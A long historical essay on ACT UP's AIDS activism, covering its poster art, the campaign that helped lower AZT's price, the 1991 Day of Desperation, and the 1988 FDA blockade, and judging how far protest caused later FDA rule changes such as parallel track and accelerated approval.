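Six men in New York designed ACT UP's best-known poster before the group existed. They had been meeting since 1985 to support one another, and their conversations soon turned to politics. The poster has a pink triangle and the words "SILENCE = DEATH" on a black background. The Nazis had marked homosexual prisoners with a pink triangle pointing down, and the designers turned it to point up. They decided against a photograph because any face would have left somebody out. They were accusing the CDC and the FDA of incompetence, but the small print of the first edition got both agencies' names wrong. ACT UP received the rights to the design and eventually corrected the names.

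On 15 April 1987 members carried the posters to New York's main post office, where people were queuing to file their tax returns before midnight. Television stations sent crews to film the queue every year, so the protesters could count on cameras without persuading an editor that AIDS was news. The poster made the group recognizable, but its slogan contained no demand, so viewers still had to learn what ACT UP wanted from the leaflets and the spokesmen.

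In July 1987 a curator who belonged to ACT UP offered the group a window at the New Museum in Manhattan. Members filled it with cardboard figures of six people, including Reagan and the television preacher Jerry Falwell, in front of a photograph of the Nuremberg trials. A slab beneath each figure quoted that person on AIDS, except for Reagan's, which was blank. Some of the artists later formed Gran Fury, a collective named after the Plymouth model that the New York police drove.

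Gran Fury borrowed the look of advertising. One member, Loring McAlpin, said the group wanted to fight for attention as hard as Coca-Cola did. In 1989 it produced a poster of three kissing couples, two of them same-sex, with the line "Kissing Doesn't Kill: Greed and Indifference Do". The line contradicted a common fear about infection and blamed companies and officials. The poster ran on buses and subway platforms in several cities. The artists also replaced copies of the *New York Times* in vending machines with their own *New York Crimes*, filled with information about AIDS.

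The technique had limits. At the Venice Biennale in 1990, Gran Fury paired a picture of the Pope with one of an erect penis to attack the Church's position on condoms, and the *New York Times* reported mostly on the work's power to shock. In its final work, in 1995, the collective conceded that its original methods could not communicate the complexities of AIDS. By then the disputes had shifted to matters such as trial design, which were too complicated to explain in a bus advertisement.

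### The campaign over the price of AZT

Burroughs Wellcome, the American subsidiary of a British company, set the price of AZT in February 1987, a month before the FDA approved the drug. Wholesalers paid $187.80 for 100 capsules, or about $8,200 a year per patient at the original dose of 12 capsules a day, before pharmacies added their margin. Patients or their insurers paid $800 to $1,000 a month, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Maker of Only AIDS Drug Cuts Price 20%*. The company argued that AZT was expensive to make and that a better drug might soon replace it. Activists answered that a Michigan cancer foundation, not Burroughs Wellcome, had invented AZT in 1964, and that a government laboratory had helped discover its use against HIV.

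The company first cut the price in December 1987, by 20 percent. It credited production savings and said it planned no further cuts. Like ACT UP, the chairman of Reagan's AIDS commission and Henry Waxman, the congressman who led the House subcommittee on health, called the new price too high.

Staley took up the issue in early 1989. He and other members met the company's representatives at its North Carolina headquarters, made their case and scouted the building for a possible protest. They waited two months for an answer. On 25 April, Staley and three others got into the building and sealed themselves inside a third-floor office using power tools and metal plates. They had brought a banner to hang in view of the nearby highway, but sheriff's deputies cut through a wall and arrested them before they could hang it.

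In New York, Signorile gave reporters a specific demand, a 25 percent price cut. He told The Daily Tar Heel (1989), the University of North Carolina's student newspaper, that analysts put the company's profit on AZT at 80 percent. This was misleading because their figure left out the cost of research, marketing and administration. Each of the four protesters posted a $5,000 bond, and one was giving interviews from a motel the same day. The State Library of North Carolina's *N&O Index Card*, a list of headlines from the Raleigh newspaper, lists "Drug maker might cut AZT price" for the next morning. But the company left the price unchanged for almost five months. It dropped the charges against the protesters in May.

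Burroughs Wellcome was badly prepared for such opponents. The Holmes Report (1993) found that the company had no program for talking to AIDS groups and left the job to a woman it had hired to answer calls from patients looking for AZT.

In August 1989 federal researchers announced that AZT also delayed illness in infected people who had few or no symptoms, and at a lower dose. The FDA had approved the drug for full-blown AIDS, which about 50,000 Americans had. The new results raised the possible market to some 600,000, so protests about the price now concerned many more people. Within two weeks, Anthony Fauci had urged a convention of doctors to press for a lower price, and the *New York Times* had run an editorial titled "AZT's Inhuman Cost". On 30 August a coalition ranging from the American Foundation for AIDS Research to ACT UP called for a substantial price cut.

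The coalition met the company on 5 September without reaching an agreement. According to an account published by the Paul Rudolph Institute, which is devoted to the architect of the company's headquarters, Staley and his colleagues announced there that ACT UP would demonstrate outside the New York Stock Exchange. They offered to call off the demonstration if the company lowered the price, but did not mention that they also planned to go inside the Exchange.

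A member who worked at the Exchange had told Staley that guards let in anyone with a trader's white badge. The team filmed traders on cigarette breaks and had a shop make badges copied from the video. Two days before the protest, three of them walked in with the morning crowd to test the badges and found an unused balcony beneath a large Exchange banner, a good background for a photograph. An older trader stopped Staley and said that his badge number was in the 3,000s although the floor had only 1,600 traders. Staley blamed a new system, and the team had its badges remade.

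On 14 September seven men entered the Exchange just before the opening bell. Three had AIDS and were taking AZT. Five chained themselves to the balcony, sounded foghorns over the bell, hung a banner reading "SELL WELLCOME" and dropped fake $100 bills onto the trading floor. The other two took photographs and passed the cameras to runners, who delivered them to the Associated Press. At noon 350 people rallied outside, according to the NYC LGBT Historic Sites Project, and activists in San Francisco and London protested the same day.

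Guards quickly removed the men and trading continued, according to UPI's report from that day, *AIDS activists arrested at stock exchange* (1989). Staley later told amfAR, however, that the protest had meant "shutting down" the Exchange, and Democracy Now! repeats the claim that it stopped trading. Wellcome was not listed on the New York Stock Exchange, so traders there could not have obeyed the banner. That mattered little to Staley, who wanted a photograph that would keep the price of AZT in the news.

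On Monday 18 September, four days later, Burroughs Wellcome cut the price by another 20 percent. The table shows how this changed the yearly cost at the original dose and at the lower dose of about five capsules a day, which the new trials had supported for most patients. The costs are calculated from the wholesale price.

| Price set in | 100 capsules, wholesale | A year at 12 capsules a day | A year at 5 capsules a day |
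|---|---|---|---|
| February 1987 | $187.80 | $8,200 | $3,400 |
| December 1987 | $150.24 | $6,600 | $2,700 |
| September 1989 | about $120 | $5,300 | $2,200 |

The company advertised that the cost of treatment had fallen by more than 70 percent since 1987. Most of that came from the smaller dose. The two price cuts together lowered the price of a capsule by 36 percent, while going from 12 capsules to five alone lowered the cost of treatment by 58 percent.

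### Why the company gave way

Staley's account for amfAR presents the meeting, the occupation, the Stock Exchange protest and the price cut as if each had led to the next. John Roszak, a television reporter, went further in 1990 and credited ACT UP with both of the company's price cuts. But the company was under a lot of other pressure to lower the price, even though the timing of the second cut fits his claim.

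Some of the pressure came from Washington. On 7 September Waxman sent Burroughs Wellcome 27 questions about what AZT cost to develop, make and sell, according to Pink Sheet's *REP. WAXMAN's AZT PRICE INQUIRY SEEKS COST BREAKDOWN*, and he scheduled hearings for early October. Government lawyers were considering an old law that could have let another firm make the drug more cheaply despite the patent. A federal program that bought AZT for patients who could not afford it was also about to run out of money. The executive director of the AIDS Action Council predicted that the price cut would make Congress more willing to renew the program's funding, some of which would have gone to Burroughs Wellcome.

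The company also had a commercial reason to cut the price of AZT. Someone close to death will pay almost anything for the only available drug, but a person who feels well, or that person's insurer, may refuse to spend $4,000 a year on prevention. There were hundreds of thousands of these potential customers, so a lower price could bring in more money. Samuel Isaly, a health-care consultant, made this argument in the Los Angeles Times article *AIDS Groups Urge Firm to Lower AZT Price*, two weeks before the Stock Exchange protest, and predicted, "The next move will be a 20% price cut." A brokerage firm had already assumed a 20% cut when it forecast that yearly sales would grow from $200 million to $1 billion by 1992. *Manufacturer Reduces Price of AZT by 20%*, also in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the company itself cited the larger market and cheaper production.

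Isaly's forecast does not rule out that protest had an effect, because he made it after months of complaints about the price and may have taken them into account. A company can also delay a price cut that would be profitable. But the April occupation had a clear demand, a photogenic stunt and a vulnerable target, and it did not lower the price. The company cut the price only after the trial results had changed its market and drawn Congress and the *New York Times* into the dispute. It would probably have done so that autumn anyway, with the Stock Exchange protest affecting the date at most.

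Staley came close to this view. In his account, published by the Paul Rudolph Institute, he says that ACT UP took almost all the credit for a coalition's work, and he calls the Stock Exchange protest "the last push". The campaign had some features of a positive radical flank effect. After the cut, the AIDS Action Council praised the company's good faith, while Mark Harrington of ACT UP said that 20 percent was not enough. The company therefore had a reasonable group to talk to and still had a reason to continue the talks. But the moderates had also brought in their own allies, so it is hard to tell whether ACT UP was helping them or they were helping ACT UP.

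The campaign may have done more for later drugs than for AZT. AZT's price annoyed federal officials so much that they began putting "reasonable price" clauses in licenses for other AIDS drugs developed with government help. Staley claimed in 2000 that no later antiviral had come near $10,000 a year. Relations with the company also improved. In 1992 it gave the American Foundation for AIDS Research money for drug trials in community clinics, enough to raise the foundation's grants for such research by nearly half, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported. Staley, who had once barricaded himself in the company's offices, shook hands with company officials at the press conference.

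### The Day of Desperation

In January 1991 ACT UP organized a much broader protest, the Day of Desperation, to bring AIDS to the forefront of discussion. A notice in an Oregon newspaper called on people to join the group's "most ambitious demonstration in history" (University of Oregon Libraries, 1991). The Gulf War began about a week before the protests, and members also complained that it was taking money and attention away from the epidemic.

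On 22 January several members slipped into the CBS studio during the evening news. Northrop, who knew the building, had helped them get in, according to Democracy Now!'s *AIDS Activism at 20, Cont'd*. Viewers saw one man chanting "Fight AIDS, not Arabs" before the network cut to a commercial. Five others entered the New York studio of *The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour*, a public television program, and some handcuffed themselves to Robert MacNeil's desk. MacNeil was off camera, so his co-anchor in Washington extended an interview and told viewers about the intruders. After the police removed them, MacNeil explained on air that they objected to so much coverage of a war that would never kill as many people as AIDS. He said the program had already spent a lot of time on AIDS and would spend more.

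The protests continued the next day. The ACT UP Oral History Project's *Day of Desperation Protests, Office of the Bronx Borough President* (1991) records one group going to the office of Fernando Ferrer, the Bronx borough president, to demand that Latino leaders respond to AIDS in their communities. Members also hung a banner reading "One AIDS death every 8 minutes" over the departure board at Grand Central Terminal, and the National Library of Medicine has a photograph of it. That rate would mean almost 66,000 deaths a year, roughly double the American toll at the time.

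The day partly worked as publicity. Millions of people could see the CBS interruption, the *New York Times* covered the disruptions, and The Anniston Star in Alabama ran an Associated Press report on page 8 (*ACT UP Protest in NY In 1991*, 1991). The American Archive of Public Broadcasting considers the NewsHour protest a success because MacNeil passed the message on to his audience.

The protests won very little as bargaining. MacNeil's promise was the only clear concession, and nobody could have held him to it because it came without a date or an amount. As a news anchor, he could at least decide to run more stories about AIDS, but nobody in either studio could end the war or move its budget to medical research. The Bronx protest targeted Ferrer by name, but its demand that he "respond to the AIDS crisis" left him free to decide what counted as a response. Burroughs Wellcome had faced a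 demand for a 25 percent price cut, so everyone could see that its 20 percent cut fell short.

But the two protests differed in their circumstances as well as their targets. In September 1989 the protesters had the support of the *New York Times* and a congressional subcommittee, and a growing market also helped their case. In January 1991 they were competing for attention with the first week of the Gulf War, so even a precise demand might have failed.

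## Protest and the change in FDA drug rules

On 11 October 1988, two years before the Day of Desperation, ACT UP took its demands to the FDA, which could grant many of them. At least a thousand people surrounded the agency's headquarters in Rockville, Maryland. Eight days later the FDA announced a faster way to approve drugs for deadly diseases, and by the end of 1992 it had adopted two more policies that gave patients earlier access to new drugs. But the FDA had started to relax its rules before ACT UP existed, and some of the people who wanted it to go further had no interest in gay rights, so the protest cannot be credited with all of these changes.

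### What the FDA already allowed

Patients could normally take an unapproved drug only by joining a trial. The FDA made occasional exceptions, known as "compassionate use", for people with no other treatment. *Unproven AIDS Therapies* (Levi, 1991), a case study based mostly on interviews with the people involved, describes the FDA's standing arrangement for cancer, which let patients get some of the National Cancer Institute's experimental drugs once there was a certain amount of evidence that they worked. There were few such exceptions for AIDS. *AIDS Activists, FDA Regulation, and the Amendment of America's Drug Constitution* (Grossman, 2016) reports that in 1984 the FDA allowed compassionate use of ganciclovir, which treats an eye infection that blinds people with AIDS, before the manufacturer had tested it in humans. The next compassionate use program, for AZT, came more than two years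 later and covered only some patients.

In May 1987 the FDA turned these exceptions into a formal program. Its "treatment IND" rule lets seriously ill patients receive a drug that researchers are still testing. Patients with an immediately life-threatening disease could get one as soon as it had passed phase 1, if no approved drug suited them and the evidence suggested it "may be effective". They did not have to join a trial. The company had to keep its trials going, but it could charge patients what the drug cost to make.

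ACT UP was too new to have caused this rule change. The FDA had first proposed a version of the rule in June 1983, during Reagan's drive to reduce regulation. It published a revised proposal on 19 March 1987, the day it approved AZT. That was a week after ACT UP's founding meeting and five days before its first demonstration. *The FDA and the Rise of the Empowered Patient* (Grossman, 2015) presents the rule as a response to AIDS activists. If so, they must have been earlier activists, such as Martin Delaney, who ran the San Francisco group Project Inform.

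Frank Young, the FDA commissioner, later told Delaney that the large drug companies' trade association "would not live with" the March proposal. Companies feared that patients who could get a drug elsewhere would avoid the trials, and that selling an unapproved drug would expose them to lawsuits, according to The Nation's *AIDS Movement Seizes Control*. The final rule let the FDA turn down a drug if the evidence gave no reasonable basis for thinking that it might work or that its risks were acceptable.

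By July 1988 the agency had granted only one of four requests for AIDS drugs under the rule, compared with four of eight for other diseases. The Nation reported that one drug had reached just 90 people. Patients' advocates complained that the FDA demanded almost as much proof for a treatment IND as for full approval. Some officials and researchers replied that if they released drugs any earlier, nobody would enroll in a trial and risk getting the placebo.

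Also in July 1988, Young announced that patients could import small amounts of unapproved drugs by mail for their own use. An FDA manual had allowed this since 1977, so the concession was smaller than it sounded. The new guidance added a requirement that patients confirm in writing that the drug was for themselves.

### The blockade in Rockville

ACT UP's members had specific grievances by then. In 1987 the FDA's outside advisers had recommended against approving ganciclovir, and the agency had tightly limited access to another drug, trimetrexate, though it loosened those limits after stormy hearings in Congress. (WETA describes a promising drug that the FDA withheld because it caused blindness. It probably means ganciclovir, which treated an infection that causes blindness.) David Barr, one of the first to suggest a protest at the FDA's building, recalled in Michigan Public (2019) that the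 agency would not even discuss access to an experimental drug that patients wanted. A women's health group had held a small "memorial service" at the building in 1975 to protest the labels on drugs containing hormones, though Barr believed that nobody had ever demonstrated there.

ACT NOW, a temporary national coalition of AIDS groups, coordinated the protest. Many supporters were already nearby because the organizers chose a date just after a Washington exhibition of the AIDS quilt, whose panels commemorate people who have died of the disease. On the afternoon before the blockade, they held a mock trial of officials outside the health department, according to the ACT UP Oral History Project's *Seize Control of the FDA*.

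In the preceding weeks, members had held teach-ins and studied a handbook of more than 40 pages on drug law and the stages of approval. ACT UP's main argument was that the FDA could grant many of its demands under existing law. It wanted the FDA to shorten the approval process and give patients free access to drugs that had passed phase 1. It called for trials to include people from every affected group and at every stage of infection, and for an end to trials that gave some patients a placebo. It also wanted Medicaid and private insurers to pay for experimental drugs.

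Jim Eigo, a main writer of the demands, opposed placebos on practical as well as moral grounds. He said three major trials had recently collapsed because too few patients would accept the risk of getting a placebo. Others took black-market drugs during a trial to protect themselves, which spoiled the results. He proposed comparing experimental drugs with one another instead. The FDA answered that a placebo trial was the fastest way to find out whether a drug worked against a disease with no known cure. An agency official also called it unethical to release AIDS drugs before proper evaluation, according to *HIV/AIDS Treatment Regulation*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School.

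The activist Douglas Crimp later said that ACT UP had sold the protest to the press in advance "almost like a Hollywood movie". Members sent out press kits and arranged interviews. On the day, protesters lined up with placards naming their home states, so that a reporter from Ohio, say, could find someone from Ohio to quote. Takach (2022), in *How AIDS Activists Fought for Patients’ Rights*, attributes the fairly supportive coverage to the information reporters had received beforehand. The *Washington Post* put the protest on its front page.

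Protesters blocked doors, walkways and roads and set off smoke bombs. Some wore lab coats marked with bloody handprints. Others lay on the ground with cardboard tombstones behind their heads. The artist David Wojnarowicz used his to complain about the exclusion of people of color from drug trials, and another read "I got the placebo", according to the Wojnarowicz Foundation. Members of ACT UP's Majority Action Committee, which campaigned for people of color with AIDS, wore T-shirts that read "WE DIE -- THEY DO NOTHING". The shirt's small print listed who "they" were, including Reagan, Bush and Bush's Democratic opponent, Michael Dukakis, according to the Gotham Center's *The majority of people dying of AIDS were people of color*. A few windows broke, and six people briefly got inside. Peter Staley climbed onto the roof of the entrance and taped up a banner.

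Estimates of the turnout range from 1,000 (fightback.nyc's *Seize Control of the FDA*) to about 1,500 (the ACT UP Oral History Project). Arrest figures range from about 150 (the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Cuts Time Required to Approve Drugs*) to 180 (fightback.nyc), and a trade newsletter that Grossman cites counted 176. Police charged most of those arrested only with loitering.

It is also unclear whether the protesters closed the FDA. Richard Klein, a longtime employee, says in Hudson Valley Press' *The AIDS Crisis and FDA, 30 Years Later* that they "functionally closed down" the agency by keeping staff out. A spokesman said at the time that about 550 people had stayed away. But some employees were at the windows taking photographs while the crowd below shouted at them to get to work. The protesters disrupted the agency's business for a day, but that by itself gave officials little reason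 to change a rule, and the publicity gave them a better one.

### The faster procedure of October 1988

On 19 October, Young announced new procedures for approving drugs for life-threatening and severely debilitating diseases. Companies could consult the FDA early about how to design their trials. If a drug did well in phase 2, the agency could approve it without phase 3 and ask for further studies once it was on the market. Reviewers would also consider how severe a disease was and whether patients had alternatives. The procedures took effect immediately as an interim rule. Approval usually took three to seven years, and the FDA said the new procedures could shorten that by a third to a half.

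The treatment IND had given certain patients access to a drug before approval, whereas the new rule allowed earlier approval, after which any doctor could prescribe the drug. By Levi's figures, skipping phase 3 would let few useless drugs through, since 29 percent of drugs dropped out at phase 1 and another 39 percent at phase 2, but only 3 to 5 percent at phase 3. The risk was missing the rarer side effects that phase 3 is meant to detect.

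Many of the people the rule was meant to please were unimpressed. Donald Abrams, an AIDS doctor in San Francisco, pointed out that the rule merely formalized what the FDA had already done for AZT, which it approved without large phase 3 trials. Mathilde Krim of the American Foundation for AIDS Research said the rule came without significant funding. The FDA's staff had fallen from 8,000 to 7,200 under Reagan, and early consultation would create more work for those who remained. Delaney said activists had got only a small part of what they needed.

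The National Gay and Lesbian Task Force, a lobbying organization that Levi then headed, went further and called the announcement a "media event" for George Bush. Bush, then vice president, was running in the presidential election three weeks later. He also chaired the administration's task force on deregulation, which had asked for the new procedures.

The Task Force also objected to the substance. It wanted the FDA to expand the treatment IND and keep testing drugs while patients took them. Levi warned that if the agency approved a drug early, there would be little control over how doctors dispensed it, and the company could charge whatever it liked. AZT's price had already shown how high that could be. One of the country's main gay organizations therefore opposed the measure that people now often describe as the protest's first victory.

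### Parallel track and early access to ddI

The next change, parallel track, came much closer to what ACT UP had demanded. It lets patients who cannot join an experimental drug's trials take the drug while the trials are still running. Eigo and ACT UP's Treatment and Data Committee first presented the idea to government researchers in April 1988, six months before the protest. Anthony Fauci, whose institute ran most of the federal AIDS trials, opposed it at first. He thought that early access would leave the trials without participants, and that the trials would help more people in the long run.

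Fauci changed his mind after many conversations with Eigo's committee and with Delaney. They argued that a trial would not lose participants if patients who were ineligible for it got the drug another way. Some participants were also breaking the rules of his researchers' trials, and parallel track might ease that problem. If a trial was no longer the only way to get a drug, those who joined might be more willing to follow its rules. In June 1989 Fauci endorsed the idea in a speech in San Francisco, without warning his superiors or the FDA, which would have to carry it out.

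That August, a wide range of AIDS organizations signed a joint definition. They wanted parallel track to begin once researchers had found a tolerably safe dose and some early evidence of benefit. They listed the patients who should qualify:

- those whose condition had no standard treatment, or who could not tolerate it or were getting worse on it
- those who needed another medicine that the trial forbade
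- those who lived too far from a trial or were too sick to take part.

Consumer advocates supported the idea with reservations. William Schultz of Public Citizen, an organization that usually pressed the FDA to be stricter, proposed laetrile as a test case for any such program. Laetrile was a cancer remedy made from apricot pits that had no proven benefit. It could presumably pass a safety test, so a program that required only proof of safety would allow it. Some activists thought anyone should be able to choose an untested drug. Others, including the head of a gay physicians' AIDS task force, thought such freedom would lead to chaos and unnecessary deaths.

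The government published a draft of the parallel track policy in May 1990 and the final version in April 1992. The policy covered people with HIV who had no satisfactory treatment and could not take part in a trial. Some commenters wanted the FDA to wait until a drug's phase 2 trials were full before letting anyone else get it. The agency refused because patients who could join those trials were ineligible for parallel track.

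People with AIDS were able to get ddI before the policy was final. The drug attacked HIV in much the same way as AZT and at first seemed less toxic. In June 1989, after promising early results, ACT UP opened talks with the FDA and the manufacturer, Bristol-Myers, about early access. The company and the FDA wanted a narrow release, while the activists wanted ddI for anyone willing to take an informed risk. In late July all the parties met in New York with doctors who treated AIDS patients. They agreed to release ddI to patients with "no other options", then spent the next two months arguing over what that meant.

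The health secretary announced the result on 28 September 1989. Patients who could not tolerate AZT would get ddI under a treatment IND, and those getting worse despite AZT would get it in a separate safety study with no placebo. Patients in both groups were eligible only if they could not join a trial, either because they did not qualify or because none was close enough. Bristol-Myers supplied the drug free. The FDA had only phase 1 data, which give little evidence of whether a drug works. Researchers planned to answer that question in three phase 2 trials with 2,600 patients.

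By late November many patients were receiving ddI through the early-access program, but the trials were filling slowly, and some researchers blamed the program. Bristol-Myers replied that its records showed patients were following the rules, and activists said that the government's AIDS trials had always been slow to recruit. Levi found hardly any data that could settle the matter, because nobody had set up an independent evaluation.

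### Accelerated approval

In October 1991 the FDA approved ddI before the phase 2 trials were complete. The agency relied on a surrogate marker, a laboratory measure that stands in for survival or illness. For AIDS the usual marker was the CD4 immune-cell count, which can change within months, whereas a trial that measures survival may take years. But a drug may improve the count without helping the patient.

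The FDA proposed a general rule along these lines in April 1992, approved a third AIDS drug conditionally that June, and adopted the rule in December. Under the rule, known as accelerated approval, the agency can approve a drug for a serious or life-threatening disease if the drug's effect on a surrogate marker is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then confirm the benefit in further studies. Patients could now get a drug by ordinary prescription on evidence that would previously have justified only wider testing. Even activists soon disagreed about whether this helped patients, and in 1994 Time's *Let's Not Be Too Hasty* quoted one who said they had been "naive".

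These rules outlasted the politics that produced them. In 1997 Congress wrote into law the treatment IND, the October 1988 procedure and an expanded form of accelerated approval.

### How far the FDA met the demands

The table sets the protesters' demands against what followed. Its last column shows what was already under way before the protest.

| Demand in October 1988 | What followed | Under way before 11 October 1988 |
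|---|---|---|
| Faster approval | October 1988: approval possible after phase 2. December 1992: approval possible on a surrogate marker | AZT had taken the faster route in 1987, and Bush's task force had asked for the October procedure |
| Release of ganciclovir and other drugs for AIDS-related infections | June 1989: the FDA approved ganciclovir and aerosol pentamidine, a pneumonia drug | Ganciclovir had been in compassionate use since 1984 |
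| Access to drugs after phase 1 | September 1989: early access to ddI. April 1992: final parallel track policy | The treatment IND existed from May 1987. ACT UP proposed parallel track in April 1988 |
| Free experimental drugs | September 1989: free ddI, but no general rule | Nothing comparable |
| No placebo trials | No general ban | The FDA had barred placebo-only groups from AIDS trials after approving AZT, though it still defended placebos where no effective drug existed |
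| Trials open to every affected group | None of these rules required it. Parallel track gave some excluded patients the drug outside the trial | Nothing comparable |
| Insurance for experimental drugs | None of these rules required it | Nothing comparable |

Staley said in 2023 that the FDA "caved to almost all of our demands within nine months", according to WETA. This is too generous, but there is a basis for the nine months. By mid-July 1989 the agency had introduced the October procedure and approved the two drugs for infections, and Fauci had endorsed parallel track. On 19 July, nine months to the day after Young's announcement, the assistant secretary for health described to Congress a version of parallel track very close to the activists' own.

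But the final parallel track policy was almost three years away, and the demands about placebos, insurance and access to trials were still largely unmet. ACT UP did not behave at the time as though it had won, either. In June 1989 Staley himself helped present the group's document *A National AIDS Treatment Research Agenda* at a conference in Montreal. ACT UP's revision that September demanded, among much else, full voting members on the FDA's advisory committees.

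### What moved the FDA

At a reunion in 2018, David Kessler, who succeeded Young as commissioner, seemed to suggest that the FDA would have approved the new drugs in due time without the activists. Staley complained to POZ, a magazine for people with HIV, that Kessler was writing the activists out of the story and had not mentioned parallel track, which ACT UP designed. The FDA could have reached some of the same policies by itself, but most of the patients who were waiting would have died during a delay of a few years. How much the activists mattered also varies from one rule to another.

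The protest deserves the least credit for the first change that followed it, the October 1988 procedure. Young said he had been working on the procedure for four years. Even if he exaggerated, officials could hardly have written a federal regulation in the eight days between the protest and the announcement. The protest might still have affected the date of the announcement, because ACT UP had been preparing openly for at least a month and the FDA had met AIDS groups while drafting the rule. But the election on 8 November could explain the date equally well. Representative Ted Weiss, whose subcommittee oversaw the agency, called the procedure "a politically timed restatement" of what the FDA could already do. The protest probably brought the announcement forward by a few weeks at most.

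Bush's task force was part of a broader campaign by free-market critics, who thought that the 1962 requirement to prove that a drug worked took too much time. In April 1988 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, complained that clinical trials could last ten years and produce over 80,000 pages of data for a single drug. The *Wall Street Journal* ran editorials on AIDS drugs that June and July. On the evening of the protest, the conservative commentator Pat Buchanan told Staley on CNN that he agreed with him, because people with AIDS should be free to take what they wanted. Grossman quotes the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who found that activists knew how well their demands matched this older conservative agenda.

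The two sides wanted different things. ACT UP's members said they wanted only a faster process, not drugs without proof of safety or efficacy. Mark Harrington wanted drug companies to be "more accountable to the public, not less". The Nation's *Patient Rights Groups Are Learning the Wrong Lessons From ACT UP* argues that groups are mistaken when they now invoke ACT UP to deregulate the FDA further. But some AIDS activists did support deregulation. Reason's *Uneasy Access* (1992) describes a California group that backed a Republican congressman's bill to make the FDA approve drugs on less evidence. The free-market magazine still credited ACT UP and similar groups with pushing the FDA into faster approvals.

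The alliance probably helped most by making concessions easy for a Republican administration. Young could present the same rule to conservatives as less regulation and to patients as compassion. Liberals in Congress had resisted. Weiss and Senator Edward Kennedy had condemned the treatment IND proposal in 1987, and Waxman worried about unsafe drugs. Yet Levi notes that many congressional leaders who had attacked that rule later supported early access to ddI. The free-market critics are unlikely to have persuaded them, but dying patients who themselves asked for the drugs may have.

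Public opinion was not much of an obstacle either. In a February 1988 American Medical Association poll, 68 percent of respondents already favored the kind of early access that the treatment IND offered, although WETA describes the strict rules as popular. In a differently worded Roper poll in May 1989, 79 percent supported wider access to experimental AIDS drugs. Americans had also sided against the FDA before AIDS activism began. In the 1970s Congress overturned the agency's limits on vitamin pills and suspended its ban on the sweetener saccharin after enormous protests, and half the states legalized laetrile. *Will 20th century patient safeguards be reversed in the 21st century?*, a commentary in the BMJ, calls people with AIDS the first effective challenge to the agency's growing authority, but these defeats came earlier. The 1970s campaigners had worked mainly through legislatures, though,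 while the AIDS activists got the agency itself to change how it handled prescription drugs.

Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010), on which Grossman draws, helps explain why the FDA would respond to a protest outside its building. Carpenter argues that the agency's authority over drug companies rests largely on its reputation with Congress, doctors, scientists and the public. After thalidomide, the FDA was known for protecting people from bad drugs, and the protesters used tombstones to accuse it of killing people. Young's response fits this account. A week after the protest, he told reporters that the FDA had "a heart as well as a mind", and elsewhere he insisted that it was not part of the problem. But approving another thalidomide would have damaged the agency's reputation even more, which may be why it kept the final decision for itself in every one of these reforms. We cannot use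 the theory to separate the protest's effect from that of the *Wall Street Journal*, since both the protesters and the newspaper were attacking the FDA's reputation.

ACT UP's influence is clearest in parallel track. Its members devised the policy, spent over a year arguing for it and won over Fauci, the official who mattered most. One objection is that their conversations with Fauci began before the October protest, and he did not work for the FDA. Another is that some FDA officials saw nothing new in the policy. Ellen Cooper, who ran the agency's antiviral division, maintained that it had always been able to release drugs early and needed no written policy to do so. Her claim is hard to reconcile with how rarely the agency had done it for AIDS.

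Levi emphasizes the rivalry between Fauci and Young, which he describes as a "bidding war" for the AIDS community's support. One activist thought Young was tired of being "out-Fauci-ed". Young was under attack in Congress, and Levi thinks he saw the activists as perhaps his last strong supporters. Activists had harshly criticized Fauci personally. When Fauci endorsed parallel track, Young told the *New York Times* that he had been pushing it just as hard. The rivalry largely depended on the protests, since both men wanted support that only activists could give, and demonstrations made activists' hostility unpleasant and their approval valuable. Young was evidently worried. A few months after the blockade, he opened a speech by warning people to stand clear of him and thumping his bulletproof vest.

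Bristol-Myers was an unusually willing partner for the activists on ddI. It believed in the drug and had looked for a faster route to approval before the publicity began. Early access brought it good press, in contrast to Burroughs Wellcome, and a legal way to introduce ddI to most of the country's AIDS doctors before approval. The FDA says that some form of early access was being discussed as soon as the phase 1 results were in. A small release would therefore probably have happened without the activists, but they made it larger. They initially demanded access for everyone, the company and the FDA started with a narrow group, and the final terms fell in between. Abrams, who feared for the trials, called the decision "a matter of acquiescing to political pressure".

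Accelerated approval has the most mixed origins. The approval of ddI set the precedent, and the FDA might not have approved it so quickly without the activists who had made the drug famous. But a presidential committee on cancer and AIDS drugs had also recommended earlier access in 1990. In 1991 the White House's Council on Competitiveness, which had taken over the campaign against regulation, published its own plan for faster drug approval. Kessler ran the FDA when it wrote the rule. The blockade had taken place four years earlier, and its effect on the rule was at most indirect.

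In *New Rules for New Drugs*, Edgar and Rothman (1990) argue that the AIDS epidemic as a whole shifted drug regulation from minimizing risk to encouraging innovation. It does seem likely that any country would have loosened its rules somewhat when tens of thousands of young people were dying and only one drug was on the market. Grossman gives the activists more credit and concludes that drug regulation would now be very different without them. His conclusion is reasonable if it refers to their whole campaign, which included smuggling drugs, lobbying Congress and holding long meetings with Fauci and Bristol-Myers. It is much harder to defend for the blockade alone.

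## How activists gained expertise and seats on research committees

ACT UP's long talks with Fauci and Bristol-Myers depended on a small group of members who could discuss a drug trial with the people who ran it. Most of them had no scientific training when they joined. By the early 1990s, several had seats on the committees that planned the government's AIDS trials. Their success helped split ACT UP, because other members distrusted the officials and companies the group worked with or could not get the same access.

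### The Treatment and Data Committee

These members belonged to the Treatment and Data Committee, which began as the Issues Committee, according to fightback.nyc's *Treatment and Data Committee*. It studied medical research and taught the rest of ACT UP how new drugs were developed, so that protesters would demand things that could help. Iris Long, the chemist who taught its first members, was one of the few with a scientific background. In #MEAction's *Lessons from the AIDS Movement*, Staley says the others began with introductory immunology textbooks, gave one another assignments and asked experts for help.

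The committee first focused on the FDA, but faster approval was of little use if few drugs were ready for it. By the late 1980s it had turned to the AIDS Clinical Trials Group, a network of 47 units, mostly at universities and medical centers, that tested AIDS drugs for Fauci's institute. Scientists from the network sat on the committees that decided which drugs to test and how. Mark Harrington accused them of funding large trials of AZT and similar drugs, which many of them studied, while neglecting the infections that killed patients.

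In June 1989 ACT UP took these complaints to the international AIDS conference in Montreal. Activists pushed their way into the opening ceremony and released a 15-page research plan, *A National AIDS Treatment Research Agenda*. The plan "wowed" the scientists there, according to *25 Years Ago* (Staley, 2014). In it, ACT UP demanded full voting seats on the trials group's executive committee, the committee that helped choose drugs for testing, and the ethics board of every hospital that ran an AIDS trial.

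### How protesters became credible to scientists

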